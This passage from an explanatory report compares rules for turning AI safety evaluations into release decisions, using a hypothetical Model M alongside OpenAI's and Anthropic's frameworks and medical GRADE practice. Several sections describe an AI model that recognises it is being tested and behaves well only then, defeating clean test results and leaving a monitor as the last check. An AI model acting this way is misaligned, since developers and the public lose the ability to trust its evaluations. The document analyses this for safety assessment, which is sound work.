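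A simple remedy is to divide the permitted doubt among the requirements. A developer that wants at least 95% confidence in five requirements together, however they depend on one another, can ask for 99% on each. With 20 requirements, it would need 99.75% on each. This can require fairly few extra trials when the evidence is a count of clean trials. For example, showing that Model M meets its 1% limit on violations would take about 460 clean trials at 99% confidence, instead of 300 at 95%.

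### Twenty gates and a sound model

The same rule can also be too strict, because a sound model sometimes fails a test by chance. If there are 20 independent gates, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, a sound model passes them all with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The developer would wrongly block it 64% of the time.

To bring the overall false-alarm rate back to 5%, the developer would have to cut the rate at each gate to about 0.26%. If it does this by lowering the thresholds, it will miss more unsafe models. Suppose the noise in a test score follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve, and an unsafe model's true score is three standard deviations below a sound model's. A gate with a 5% false-alarm rate catches the unsafe model 91% of the time, but one with a 0.26% rate catches it only 58% of the time. Running the test about twice as many times would restore the 91%, so the developer can avoid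 the trade-off if it can do the extra testing.

Noise also biases the minimum downward. Suppose a model is equally good on five dimensions, and each score equals the true value plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same standard deviation. The lowest of the five scores will then be, on average, about 1.16 standard deviations below the true value. The gap would be 0.56 with two dimensions and 1.87 with 20. A developer that tests more dimensions will therefore tend to report a worse minimum for the same model.

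The bias is large enough to change decisions. Suppose a model has a true value of 0.65 on all five dimensions, the threshold is 0.60, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05. The model's lowest score will average about 0.59, and it will fail at least one gate 58% of the time. Four times as many test runs would halve the noise and reduce the failure rate to 11%.

### OpenAI's first scorecard

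OpenAI adopted a version of the minimum rule in December 2023. The first ("beta") version of its Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2023) tracked four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Staff were to rate each category low, medium, high or critical, once for the model without safeguards ("pre-mitigation") and once with them ("post-mitigation"). OpenAI would deploy a model only if its post-mitigation score was medium or below, and would continue developing it only if that score was high or below.

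One category was enough to trigger these commitments. OpenAI reasoned that waiting for all the categories to rise would be less safe, because capabilities in different fields do not necessarily improve at the same rate. It applied the same logic when defining the levels. For example, a model counted as high on weapons if it either enabled an expert to develop a novel threat or gave meaningful help to someone with only basic training.

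Two releases show how OpenAI combined category ratings into one overall rating. OpenAI's *GPT-4o system card* reports low risk in three categories and borderline medium risk in persuasion. OpenAI used the highest category rating as the overall rating, so GPT-4o was rated medium. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* reports medium risk in three categories and low risk only in cybersecurity, and that model was also rated medium overall. The two models got the same overall rating even though GPT-4o was borderline medium in one category and o3-mini was medium in three. This did not affect the decision, since both models were within the ceiling, but the difference was not visible from the overall rating alone.

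The ceiling was also less rigid than it looks. A model that scored high without safeguards could still be deployed once safeguards brought it down to medium, and OpenAI noted that deploying only to trusted parties might be an effective safeguard. OpenAI's leadership made the final decision and could act without the advisory group, although the board could reverse that decision. OpenAI described its own thresholds as "speculative".

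OpenAI replaced this version in April 2025. The bigger change was to how it checked safeguards. In 2023 OpenAI planned to repeat the tests with the safeguards in place and require a medium rating, but the 2025 version replaced that fixed ceiling with the advisory group's judgment. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing a "high risk" model if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger, whereas the limit had previously been medium. This slightly overstates the contrast, because the old limit applied after safeguards.

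OpenAI also stopped testing for persuasion before release, and said it would rely on its terms of service and on monitoring how people used its models. Persuasion was the category that had set GPT-4o's overall rating.

### Anthropic's pause over its misuse classifiers

In a more recent case, Anthropic held back new models because one safeguard was not good enough. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by the company's chief executive, argues that the risk of misuse depends on what safeguards developers put in place and how they test them. In a passage quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful requests. He wrote that the classifiers were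 "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

Johnson's headline gives the length of this pause in general release as six weeks, but that figure comes from a separate decision, reported by Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Anthropic moved pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, from November to January to improve its security and alignment work. Six weeks is the minimum length of that delay. The pause in general release has no fixed length and depends on the classifiers. Models already on sale stayed available.

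The release decision works like a gate, since the classifiers' shortfall was enough to stop general release. But failing a gate need not have the same consequence for every use. Anthropic restricted but did not ban a frontier model's internal use while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. The weakness of this rule is that the standard is whatever Anthropic believes more capable models need, so outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the classifiers had improved enough or the company had relaxed the standard.

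### The temptation to move a gate

One failed gate can delay a valuable product, so a developer has a reason to weaken the gates. The developer can drop a requirement, lower a threshold, redefine what counts as a failure, or rerun a test until the model passes. If a test catches an unsafe model 91% of the time and the runs are independent, that model has more than a one-in-three chance of passing at least once in five tries. Each gate therefore needs a rule about retesting as well as a threshold.

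Both OpenAI and Anthropic have changed requirements they had set for themselves. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in 2023 Anthropic promised to define the fourth of its AI Safety Levels by the time its models reached the third. In May 2025 it treated Claude Opus 4 as a level-three model without having publicly defined level four. Anthropic said it had ruled out the need for level-four protections. That may well have been true, but Anthropic had promised to define the next standard before it was needed, when there would be less pressure to make it convenient.

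Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy organisation, had a similar worry about OpenAI's 2025 revision. She told Goldman and Kahn that it would be troubling if companies gave risks lower priority just as their models came closer to posing them. Persuasion is weaker evidence of this than it first appears, because it was not blocking either GPT-4o or o3-mini, which were both within the medium ceiling. Another safety researcher also thought it reasonable to handle such an ill-defined risk through terms of service.

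The main reply in favour of gates is that they are easy to check and hard to argue away. An outsider who has the thresholds and results can work out the verdict without knowing any weights or trusting anyone's overall impression. Changes to the rule are also easier to see. Critics could object to OpenAI's revision because the earlier version had plainly ruled out deploying anything above medium, but they might never find out if a committee became slightly more tolerant from one release to the next. This argument is strong only if the developer publishes its thresholds before the results come in.

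Gates can also give a developer a reason to fix a weak safeguard. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports Amodei's proposal for a law to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. According to Johnson, Amodei prefers this to limits on computing power because it rewards companies for building safer technology, and he suggested that a federal centre could decide when a pause was warranted. An outside body would also make it harder for a developer to change its own gates.

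It is unclear how much a company loses by stopping. Amodei called the six-week training delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Yet *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One day's trading is weak evidence of the long-run effect, but investors did not obviously punish the company for the delay.

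### How medicine uses the lowest rating

GRADE, a system that panels use when writing treatment guidelines, applies a version of the minimum rule with exceptions. The panel rates the certainty of the evidence on each outcome, such as deaths or side effects, as high, moderate, low or very low. It also decides which outcomes are critical to the recommendation. The overall rating is the lowest rating among the critical outcomes, and outcomes that are important but not critical do not count.

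In an example from CDC's *Chapter 10*, part of a handbook for the advisers who help set American vaccine policy, the certainty of the evidence is high for fewer deaths, moderate for serious side effects and fewer hospital admissions, and low for quality of life. Quality of life is classed as important but not critical, so the overall rating is moderate, the lowest among the three critical outcomes.

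GRADE's justification is that overall confidence cannot be higher than the lowest confidence in any critical outcome. This is the upper Fréchet bound in words. It shows only that the lowest rating is an upper limit on overall confidence, but GRADE uses it as the overall rating. A panel probably has no easy alternative, because it has four ordered categories and no probabilities to multiply. The overall rating may still be too high when several critical outcomes are uncertain.

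The overall rating depends heavily on which outcomes the panel calls critical. In one of GRADE's examples, patients on ventilators are given antibiotics to prevent infections. High-quality evidence shows that this reduces infections, but the evidence on whether it breeds resistant bacteria is low-quality. The overall rating is low if the panel considers resistance critical, and high if it considers resistance important but not critical. An AI developer can similarly change the deployment decision by choosing which evaluations are gates and which are background information.

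GRADE lets a panel stop treating an outcome as critical if it turns out not to matter much, for example because a feared side effect is very rare, or if any plausible effect on that outcome would lead to the same recommendation. For people at high risk of heart disease, there was high-quality evidence that statins prevent heart attacks and strokes and that serious side effects were unusual and reversible, but only moderate-quality evidence on coronary deaths. GRADE rates the overall evidence as high quality because the other benefits were reason enough to take the drug and an increase in deaths was very unlikely. The CDC adds that the overall certainty cannot be higher than the certainty about a critical harm.

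The minimum certainty rating limits how firmly a panel can recommend a treatment, but the panel still weighs the benefits and harms, and a low rating does not rule the treatment out. *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025) explains that panels generally make strong recommendations only when certainty is high or moderate, and that low certainty nearly always leads to a conditional recommendation. For an AI model, the closest equivalent to a conditional recommendation would be a restricted release.

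### The verdict on Model M

Model M's lowest score, 0.55 for monitoring, is below the threshold of 0.60, so the developer cannot approve it for general release. Raising any of the other four scores would not change this. A model that scored 0.61 on all five dimensions would pass, even though it would score far lower than Model M on four of them.

The rule shows that the monitor has to improve from catching 82% of planted violations to catching 90%, but it does not specify whether to restrict, delay or withhold the model in the meantime. Under a rule like OpenAI's in 2023, the developer could limit access to trusted users and then reassess the risk for that narrower deployment.

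GRADE's exception for statins would not apply to Model M. In the statin case, the uncertain outcome was an additional benefit that the panel did not need to make its recommendation. Monitoring concerns a harm, and the developer has no comparable reason to think that the answer would not affect the decision.

A better objection is that monitoring and alignment may not be in series, because harm on this pathway requires both that the model commit a serious violation and that the monitor miss it. The clean test suites imply a violation rate below about 1%. At that upper limit, a monitor that misses 18% of violations would let through about 1,800 per million tasks, compared with about 1,000 for one that meets the requirement. Whether this difference justifies a veto depends on how much harm a missed violation does and how far the developer trusts the 1% limit. If Model M behaved well only because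 it recognized the tests, the limit would not hold after release, and the monitor might be the only protection left.

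## Averaging and scoring across dimensions

The minimum rule blocks Model M only because of its monitor. Under a scoring rule, the developer decides how much better one result must be to make up for a given shortfall in another. Multi-criteria decision analysis is the study of how to make such trade-offs consistently, and governments have used it for decisions as large as where to store nuclear waste.

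### The additive value function

Dodgson, Spackman and colleagues (2009), whose *Multi-criteria analysis* was a British government manual until 2024, credit Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa with the first complete account of the field, in 1976. In the most common method, the analyst converts each result xⱼ into a score vⱼ(xⱼ) from 0 to 1, gives each criterion a weight wⱼ so that the weights add up to 1, and calculates

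V = w₁v₁(x₁) + w₂v₂(x₂) + … + wₙvₙ(xₙ).

The conversion into scores need not be linear. In one of the manual's examples, extra office space adds a lot of value up to about 250 square metres and less after that.

Adding the terms is justified only if the criteria are mutually preference independent, meaning that the trades someone would accept among some of the criteria don't depend on the levels of the others. Dodgson and colleagues give the example of a restaurant meal, where most people can choose a main dish without looking at the wine list, but the wine they want depends on the dish. Criteria can be correlated and still meet this condition. Cars with better interiors tend to cost more, but a buyer can judge the interior without knowing the price.

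Model M's criteria do not satisfy this condition. A monitor that met the requirement would stop 800 more violations per million tasks if the violation rate were at its 1% limit, but only 8 more if the rate were 0.01%. How much reliability the developer should give up for a better monitor therefore depends on the alignment result. One remedy is to merge alignment and monitoring into a single criterion, the expected number of violations the monitor misses.

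### A weight is an exchange rate

A weight has no meaning until someone fixes the range of the scale it applies to, so the common practice of weighting criteria by importance is a mistake. For example, if a developer choosing between two versions of a model gives monitoring and reliability equal weight, those weights have no meaning until the developer fixes the range of each scale.

| | Version A | Version B |
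|---|---|---|
| Planted violations caught | 82% | 92% |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 97% | 85% |
| Average, with both scales running from 0% to 100% | 0.895 | 0.885 |
| Average, with the monitoring scale running from 80% to 100% | 0.535 | 0.725 |

Version A scores higher on the first pair of scales and version B on the second, although the weights and the facts are the same. On the first pair, one percentage point of detection counts as much as one point of task completion, and on the second it counts as much as five. To keep the original trade-off after narrowing the monitoring scale, the developer would have to cut the monitoring weight to a fifth of the reliability weight.

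Swing weighting is the usual way to avoid this error. Participants first pick the criterion on which a swing from the worst level to the best matters most to them, and give that swing 100 points. They then score the swing on each other criterion relative to it, so one that matters half as much gets 50. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), the guidance that replaced the manual, gives the example of a family buying a car. Safety may matter more to them than anything else, but if all the cars on their list are about equally safe, it should have little weight in their choice.

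If several versions of a model all refuse nearly every request about biological weapons, biology should have a small weight in choosing among them, because they barely differ on it. A developer could easily reuse those weights to decide whether to release any version at all, but they would be badly wrong for that decision, because the biology scale would then have to run from no help to full help with a weapon. To decide about one model, the developer needs fixed scales and weights that reflect the full range of each scale.

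### Model M passes

Suppose Model M's developer gives the five scores equal weight and approves any model with a total of at least 0.75. The total is

(0.85 + 0.90 + 0.95 + 0.55 + 0.90) / 5 = 0.83,

so the developer approves the model. The result is not even close. The other four scores average 0.90, so the monitoring score would have to drop below 0.15 before the model failed. If the score stayed at 0.55, monitoring would need more than 43% of the total weight to change the verdict.

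The geometric mean, which is the fifth root of the product of the five scores, penalises uneven results more heavily. Model M's geometric mean is about 0.815, which also passes. With this mean, the model would fail only if its monitoring score fell below about 0.36.

The best-known switch from the arithmetic mean to the geometric mean is in the Human Development Index, which combines scores for life expectancy, education and income. The United Nations Development Programme made the change in 2010 so that a good score on one dimension would make up less for a poor score on another. A country with scores of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.30 has an arithmetic mean of 0.70, so it ranks above a country with 0.65 on all three. With the geometric mean, it scores 0.62 and ranks below that country.

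The change also altered the exchange rates between scores in a way that is harder to defend. Under a geometric mean with equal weights, a 1% change in any score has the same effect on the total. If a country scores 0.60 on life expectancy and 0.30 on income, a gain of 0.01 on income roughly offsets a loss of 0.02 on life expectancy. The lower the income score, the smaller the gain in income needed to offset a given loss in life expectancy. For Model M, a gain of 0.01 on monitoring counts for as much as a gain of about 0.017 on alignment. A developer that chooses the geometric mean commits to that rate, whether or not it wants it.

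### When a weighted sum keeps a veto

A weighted sum can still give a criterion a veto if the criterion has enough weight. Suppose a model scores zero on criterion j. Its total is highest when it has perfect scores on everything else, and is then 1 − wⱼ. The zero is certain to block approval only if this total is below the threshold t, which means that

wⱼ > 1 − t.

For every criterion to have this power, even the smallest weight must exceed 1 − t. The smallest of n weights can't be more than 1/n, so the threshold has to satisfy

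t > 1 − 1/n.

With five equally weighted criteria, the threshold must be above 0.80 for a zero on any one of them to veto deployment, and with 20 it must be above 0.95. Model M's developer gives each of its five criteria a weight of 0.20 and uses a threshold of 0.75, so no criterion has a veto. A model that gave full help with biological weapons would pass with a total of 0.80 if it scored perfectly on the other four criteria. At a threshold of 0.75, a criterion needs a weight above 0.25 to have a veto, so at most three of the five could have one.

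These figures assume a score of zero, but a developer would normally want to block a model at scores well above that. Suppose any score below 0.60 should block deployment. A model that scores just under 0.60 on one dimension and 1 on the rest has a total just under 1 − 0.40wⱼ, or 0.92 with five equal weights, so the threshold would have to be at least that high. A model that scores 0.90 on all five dimensions would then fail, despite being far above 0.60 on each. A developer that wants a veto at 0.60 would do better to write it as a separate rule.

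If a model scores zero on any dimension, its geometric mean is zero, whatever the weights. But this offers little protection in practice. With equal weights and a threshold of 0.75, a model could score 0.24 on one of five dimensions and still pass if its other scores were perfect.

### Between the mean and the minimum

In 1988 Ronald Yager proposed ordered weighted averages, a family of rules that includes both the mean and the minimum. The analyst sorts the scores from best to worst and assigns each weight to a position in that order instead of to a particular criterion. Equal weights give the mean, and putting all the weight on the last position gives the minimum. Model M's sorted scores are 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.55. With weights of 0.10, 0.10, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.40, its total is 0.755, just enough to pass.

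If the other four positions share the remaining weight equally, Model M fails once the last position has more than 43% of the weight. This threshold is the same as for a weight on monitoring, but here it applies to whichever dimension scores worst. This rule suits a developer who fears any serious weakness but can't predict where it will be. However, it ignores which dimension is weak, so a score of 0.55 on ordinary reliability counts as much as 0.55 on biological risk.

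Neither rule so far allows for criteria that interact, as monitoring and alignment do. The Choquet integral, named after the mathematician Gustave Choquet, allows for this by giving a weight to every group of criteria as well as to each one alone. The analyst chooses a function μ, called a capacity, that is 0 for the empty group and 1 for all the criteria together, and never falls when a group gains a member. With the scores sorted from lowest to highest, and s₍₀₎ set at 0, the total is

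C = Σ (s₍ᵢ₎ − s₍ᵢ₋₁₎) × μ(Nᵢ),

where Nᵢ is the group of criteria that score at least s₍ᵢ₎. If the weight of every group is simply the sum of its members' weights, the formula reduces to the ordinary weighted sum.

This example uses only Model M's alignment score of 0.95 and monitoring score of 0.55. Both scores are at least 0.55, so that amount counts in full. Only the alignment score is higher, by 0.40, so the total is 0.55 + 0.40 × μ(alignment).

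| Developer's view | Weight of alignment alone | Weight of monitoring alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either one gives most of the protection | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Each adds its own share | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Neither is worth much without the other | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.63 |

The first row fits a developer who trusts the clean alignment test results, and the third fits one who suspects that the model recognized it was being tested. Their disagreement over whether the monitor should have a veto is therefore about one number.

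A capacity can also express a veto, as *Choquet integral in decision analysis* (2016) describes. If the developer gives zero weight to every group that lacks monitoring, the total cannot exceed the monitoring score. Model M's total would then be 0.55.

This flexibility requires many judgments. *Using a new parsimonious AHP methodology combined with the Choquet integral* (2017) points out that the analyst needs 2ⁿ − 2 numbers for n criteria, or 30 for five. Most users therefore allow interactions only between pairs of criteria. According to *Robust sustainable development assessment with composite indices aggregating interacting dimensions* (2018), this needs one number for each criterion and one for each pair, or 15 for five criteria, and seems to be enough in most real applications. Even 15 numbers are a lot for a developer to choose without a record of past catastrophes to fit them to.

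### Sorting by majority, with vetoes

The ELECTRE methods, which Bernard Roy began developing in 1968, do not add up scores. An option qualifies for a category if it reaches the required level on enough of the criteria and isn't disastrous on any. Far exceeding the required level on a criterion counts no more than just reaching it.

da Rocha and Costa (2025), in *A Totally Non-Compensatory Multi-Criteria Method for Evaluating and Improving Level of Satisfaction*, give a small example in which three guests rate a hotel from 1 to 5 on criteria of their own choosing. Altogether there are eight ratings, with weights that add up to 64. Ratings with a combined weight of 35, or 55% of the total, are at least "middle", while 84% are at least "poor". The example requires 70%, so the hotel is classed as poor. A weighted average of the same ratings would be 2.9, which rounds to "middle", because two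 enthusiastic ratings of 5 would make up for several bad ones.

A version with vetoes, which Ersek Uyanık (2023), in *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model*, calls Electre I-Tri, has two conditions. If bⱼ is the level required on criterion j, λ is the majority threshold and vⱼ is the veto threshold, an option earns the category when

- the weights of the criteria with sⱼ ≥ bⱼ add up to at least λ;
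- sⱼ ≥ bⱼ − vⱼ on every criterion.

Suppose Model M's developer requires 0.60 for general release and 0.50 for restricted release, gives the criteria equal weight, and sets the majority threshold at 80%. Model M reaches 0.60 on four of the five dimensions, which meets the majority threshold for general release, but it falls 0.05 short on monitoring. If the developer's veto threshold allows a shortfall of up to 0.10, Model M qualifies for general release. If it allows only 0.03, the monitoring shortfall triggers the veto, and Model M qualifies for restricted release instead because it reaches 0.50 on all five dimensions.

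This rule suits a deployment judgment better than a plain average, because it has more than two outcomes and the developer has to state how large a shortfall is unacceptable. Unlike the minimum rule, it doesn't have to block a model for a harmless near miss. But a small difference in score near the veto threshold can still trigger a veto. The full method, ELECTRE-TRI, makes this less abrupt by strengthening the objection gradually as the shortfall increases. That requires more parameters, 31 for five criteria and three categories if the thresholds are the same for every category.

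The weights here are voting power, not exchange rates. Ersek Uyanık warns that the same weights mean different things in different models, so a developer can't take swing weights from a value function and reuse them in ELECTRE. Some sensible rules can't be written with weights. For example, a developer might judge that refusals and filters together are adequate, and so are user vetting and logging, but no other pair of these four safeguards is. Each adequate pair must have a combined weight of at least λ, so the four weights must add up to at least 2λ. But refusals with vetting and filters with logging are both inadequate, so the same four weights must also add up to less than 2λ. No weights can satisfy both conditions, so the developer would have to list the acceptable combinations instead.

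### What happens on AI leaderboards

Researchers rank AI models by combining many scores for each model, and they have studied how easily these rankings change. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024), the main early study, treats tasks as voters and models as candidates in order to apply Arrow's theorem, a 1950 result about voting. The theorem implies that no method of combining the tasks' rankings can satisfy a few reasonable conditions in every case. One condition is that adding a third model should not change which of two others ranks higher.

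Their example has nine tasks and ranks models by how often each beats another.

| Number of tasks | Order of the first three models | Order after adding D |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

At first A and B tie with ten wins each. Then model D is added. B beats it on all nine tasks while A beats it on only six, so B now leads by 19 wins to 16, even though neither A nor B has changed. Zhang and Hardt also tested 18 real benchmarks and found that the more the models' rankings differed from task to task, the more the overall ranking moved after irrelevant changes.

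Averaging scores instead of ranks doesn't remove the problem. Adding random labels to one task doesn't change the order of the models on that task, but it can change the order of their averages. The random labels bring the models' scores on that task closer together, so the task has less influence on the average. Narrowing the range of a scale without changing its weight has the same effect.

More recent work has found that combined rankings are often unstable in practice but can be consistent under certain conditions. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) studied a benchmark of 57 school and professional subjects that records speed and answer length as well as accuracy. In 51 subjects, they found three measures under which majority voting went in a circle. In formal logic, for example, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4. When they averaged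 ranks instead, adding a model could reverse the order of two others in 44 subjects. But they proved that majority voting gives a consistent ranking if the measures have a certain structure, such as when all the models can be placed on one line and each measure favors models near a single point on it. This held for every subject in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they checked. A developer could test for this structure before trusting a ranking.

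Leaderboards also differ in how easy they are to game. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train on to bring a given model to the top. On a benchmark of 24 tasks, the median model needed 13 under the arithmetic mean and 22 under the win rate. This is probably because a leader's mean is often well below 100%, so a model with perfect scores on about half the tasks can overtake it, while a leader on win rate already beats nearly every other model on nearly every task. The win rate was the hardest to manipulate, although it is also the method in which an irrelevant model can change the order. In a deployment judgment, a developer could similarly game the mean by raising the score on whichever dimension is easiest to improve and leaving the monitor as it is.

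Averages also favor consistent models over ones that are often best but sometimes worst. *Lost in Aggregation* (Tschalzev, Lüdtke and colleagues, 2026) studied 27 models that make predictions from tables of data. A hypothetical model added to the comparison came sixth on all 51 datasets and had the best average rank. Another hypothetical model came first on more than half of the datasets and last on the rest, and it missed the top ten on four of the five main measures. A penalty for coming last may be welcome in a safety decision, but this one arises because last place is many ranks below the middle, not because of how much harm the failure would do.

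Averaging scores can hide how models differ. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports that, for 16 combinations of AI models and the software that runs them, a single underlying factor explains 67% of the variation in scores across whole benchmarks, but only 32% across individual tasks. A developer who sees only benchmark averages could easily conclude that its models differ mainly in general ability.

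Rank reversals matter less for a release decision than for a leaderboard. If the developer scores a model on fixed scales and compares the total with a fixed threshold, a rival's new model can't affect the result. The problem returns if the developer scores its model relative to others on the market.

### The case for scoring

Scoring is useful because anyone can see the trade-offs and dispute them. In an example from the 2024 guidance with four options and four criteria, option A leads option C by 85 points to 78.5. When the analyst raises the weight of the second criterion from 50% to 60% and lowers the weights of two others, C leads by 83 to 82.5. Two people who prefer different options can see which weights they disagree about. Dodgson and colleagues add that the ranking often barely changes when the weights do, because options that do well on one criterion tend to do well on others,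 so many heated disagreements about weights don't matter. This is less likely to hold for a model like M, which has one result far below the rest.

A recorded analysis also makes an unwelcome result harder to ignore. When the United States was looking for a place to bury nuclear waste, analysts scored and ranked five sites. The Department of Energy then chose the sites ranked first, third and fifth for further study. Opponents filed 46 lawsuits, and a congressional investigation supported the analysis but found the department's decision process flawed. Without the published ranking, critics would have had much less evidence.

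Averaging also reduces the effect of noise. The model described earlier, with a true value of 0.65 on all five dimensions, fails at least one gate 58% of the time, but the average of its five scores falls below 0.60 only about 1% of the time. This is useful when every dimension is comfortably safe and the developer wants to know which of several versions is best.

Scoring works best for comparing options that are already acceptable. Under the 2024 guidance, analysts discard options that fail a minimum standard before they score the rest. If Model M's developer rules out general release because of the monitor, it could still score a restricted release against a six-week delay and decide openly how much risk it would accept for the benefit to vetted users.

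## Updating a probability: the Bayesian approach

The Bayesian approach treats Model M's clean alignment test results as evidence about whether the model has a serious alignment flaw. Under a scoring rule, the same results count as merit that can offset a weakness elsewhere. To apply the Bayesian approach, the developer states the probability of a serious flaw before testing, revises it with each result, and releases the model if the final probability is low enough given the stakes.

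### Odds and likelihood ratios

The arithmetic is easiest with odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. A probability of 20% is odds of 20 to 80, or 1/4. Odds of o correspond to a probability of o/(1 + o).

The likelihood ratio of a test result is how much more probable the result is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, is then

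odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio.

The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before a test result, and the posterior is its probability after. The likelihood ratio is how probable the result is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. A ratio above 1 raises the probability of the hypothesis, and a ratio below 1 lowers it. If sound and flawed models pass a test equally often, the ratio for a pass is 1, so passing is not evidence that a model is sound, even with a high score.

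### Three clean suites

Suppose Model M's developer puts the prior chance of a serious flaw at 20%. A sound model always passes a suite, and a flawed one passes each suite with probability 0.25, independently of the others. (Real suites often share blind spots, which would weaken the result.) Each clean suite has a likelihood ratio of 0.25/1, or 1/4, so after three of them the odds of a flaw are

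1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/256,

which is a probability of about 0.4%.

We can see why this works by imagining 320 models like Model M, of which 64 are flawed. Of the flawed models, 16 pass the first suite, four of those pass the second, and one of those passes the third. All 256 sound models pass all three suites, so one of the 257 models that pass is flawed.

The flawed model's pass rate of 0.25 matters as much as the prior. A flawed model that passes a suite of 100 tasks a quarter of the time commits a serious violation on about 1.4% of tasks. If the flaw showed on only one task in 1,000, the model would pass each suite about 90% of the time, and three clean suites would lower the probability of a flaw only from 20% to about 16%. Clean suites are therefore good evidence only against frequent misbehaviour.

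Updating is harder when a model can recognize tests. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) imagine a coding assistant with even odds of being misaligned. If a misaligned assistant wrote insecure code on 1% of tasks, 1,000 clean tests would bring the odds of misalignment below 1 in 20,000. They call this argument naive because it assumes the assistant behaves the same in tests as in use. If a misaligned assistant always recognized tests and behaved well in them, the likelihood ratio would be 1, and the odds would still be even after 1,000 clean tests.

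In the Model M example, a single failed suite would prove that the model was flawed, because sound models never fail. Suppose instead that a sound model fails one suite in 20 by bad luck. A failure then has a likelihood ratio of 0.75/0.05, or 15, and a pass has a ratio of about 0.26. One failure and two passes would leave the chance of a flaw at about 21%, almost where it began. Two more passes would bring it below 2%.

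### From a probability to a decision

Let B be what the developer and the public gain from releasing a sound model, and L what they lose from releasing a flawed one, both compared with not releasing it. If p is the chance of a flaw, release is worthwhile on average when (1 − p)B is greater than pL, which means

p < B/(B + L).

If L is fifty times B, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. Model M's probability of 0.4% is well below it, so the model passes. The table shows how the threshold changes with the ratio of L to B, and the highest prior at which three clean suites would still be enough for the model to pass.

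| Loss from a flawed model | Release threshold | Highest prior that passes | Model M, prior 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times B | 9.1% | 86% | Release |
| 50 times B | 2.0% | 56% | Release |
| 1,000 times B | 0.10% | 6% | Do not release |
| 10,000 times B | 0.01% | 0.6% | Do not release |

With a prior of 20%, the decision changes from deploying to not deploying when L reaches 256 times B. For catastrophic risks, L could easily be larger than that, and a developer would need far more evidence than three suites provide.

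The formula extends to a restricted release. Suppose giving the model only to vetted users would bring 30% of the benefit and 10% of the loss. If L is fifty times B, general release is best when the chance of a flaw is below about 1.5%, restricted release is best between about 1.5% and about 5.7%, and withholding the model is best above that.

Model M's weak monitor affects this decision only through L and cannot rule out deployment by itself. If the loss is proportional to the number of violations the monitor misses, a monitor that missed 10% of them instead of 18% would cut L from 50 to about 28 times B and raise the threshold to about 3.5%. The calculation leaves out biological weapons and every other pathway. To include them, the developer would need a probability and a loss for each one, and would compare the sum of the expected losses with the benefit.

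### Asking experts

Developers have no record of past catastrophes from which to calculate a prior, so they have to rely on judgment. Structured expert elicitation collects judgments in a way that limits some common errors. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), nine cybersecurity experts each gave a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lay within the range. They first worked alone, then discussed their reasons in a workshop, then gave new estimates alone, a format known as a Delphi study.

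*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a much larger Delphi study, asked 272 experts how probable each level of harm was over five years. According to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), the experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. But the study counted either a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses as catastrophic, and those are very different values of L. The figures also cover AI worldwide, so a developer can't use them as the prior for one model.

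Elicited forecasts can be badly wrong even when the procedure is good. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, most participants did not expect AI to match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had already matched such a team by April 2025. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the proper use and limits of elicitation for advanced AI as underexplored.

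### Pooling their answers

When experts disagree, someone has to combine their probabilities. Linear pooling takes a weighted average of the probabilities. Logarithmic pooling averages the logarithms of the odds, which amounts to taking a geometric mean of the odds:

pooled odds = o₁^w₁ × o₂^w₂ × … × oₙ^wₙ,

where the weights add up to 1. If one expert puts a probability at 0.1% and another at 50%, linear pooling gives 25%, while logarithmic pooling gives about 3%, an example from *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022).

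The choice between linear and logarithmic pooling can decide whether a model is released. Suppose nine of ten reviewers put the chance of a flaw at 0.1% after seeing all the evidence, and the tenth puts it at 50%. The linear pool is about 5%, above the 2% threshold, but the logarithmic pool is about 0.2%, far below it.

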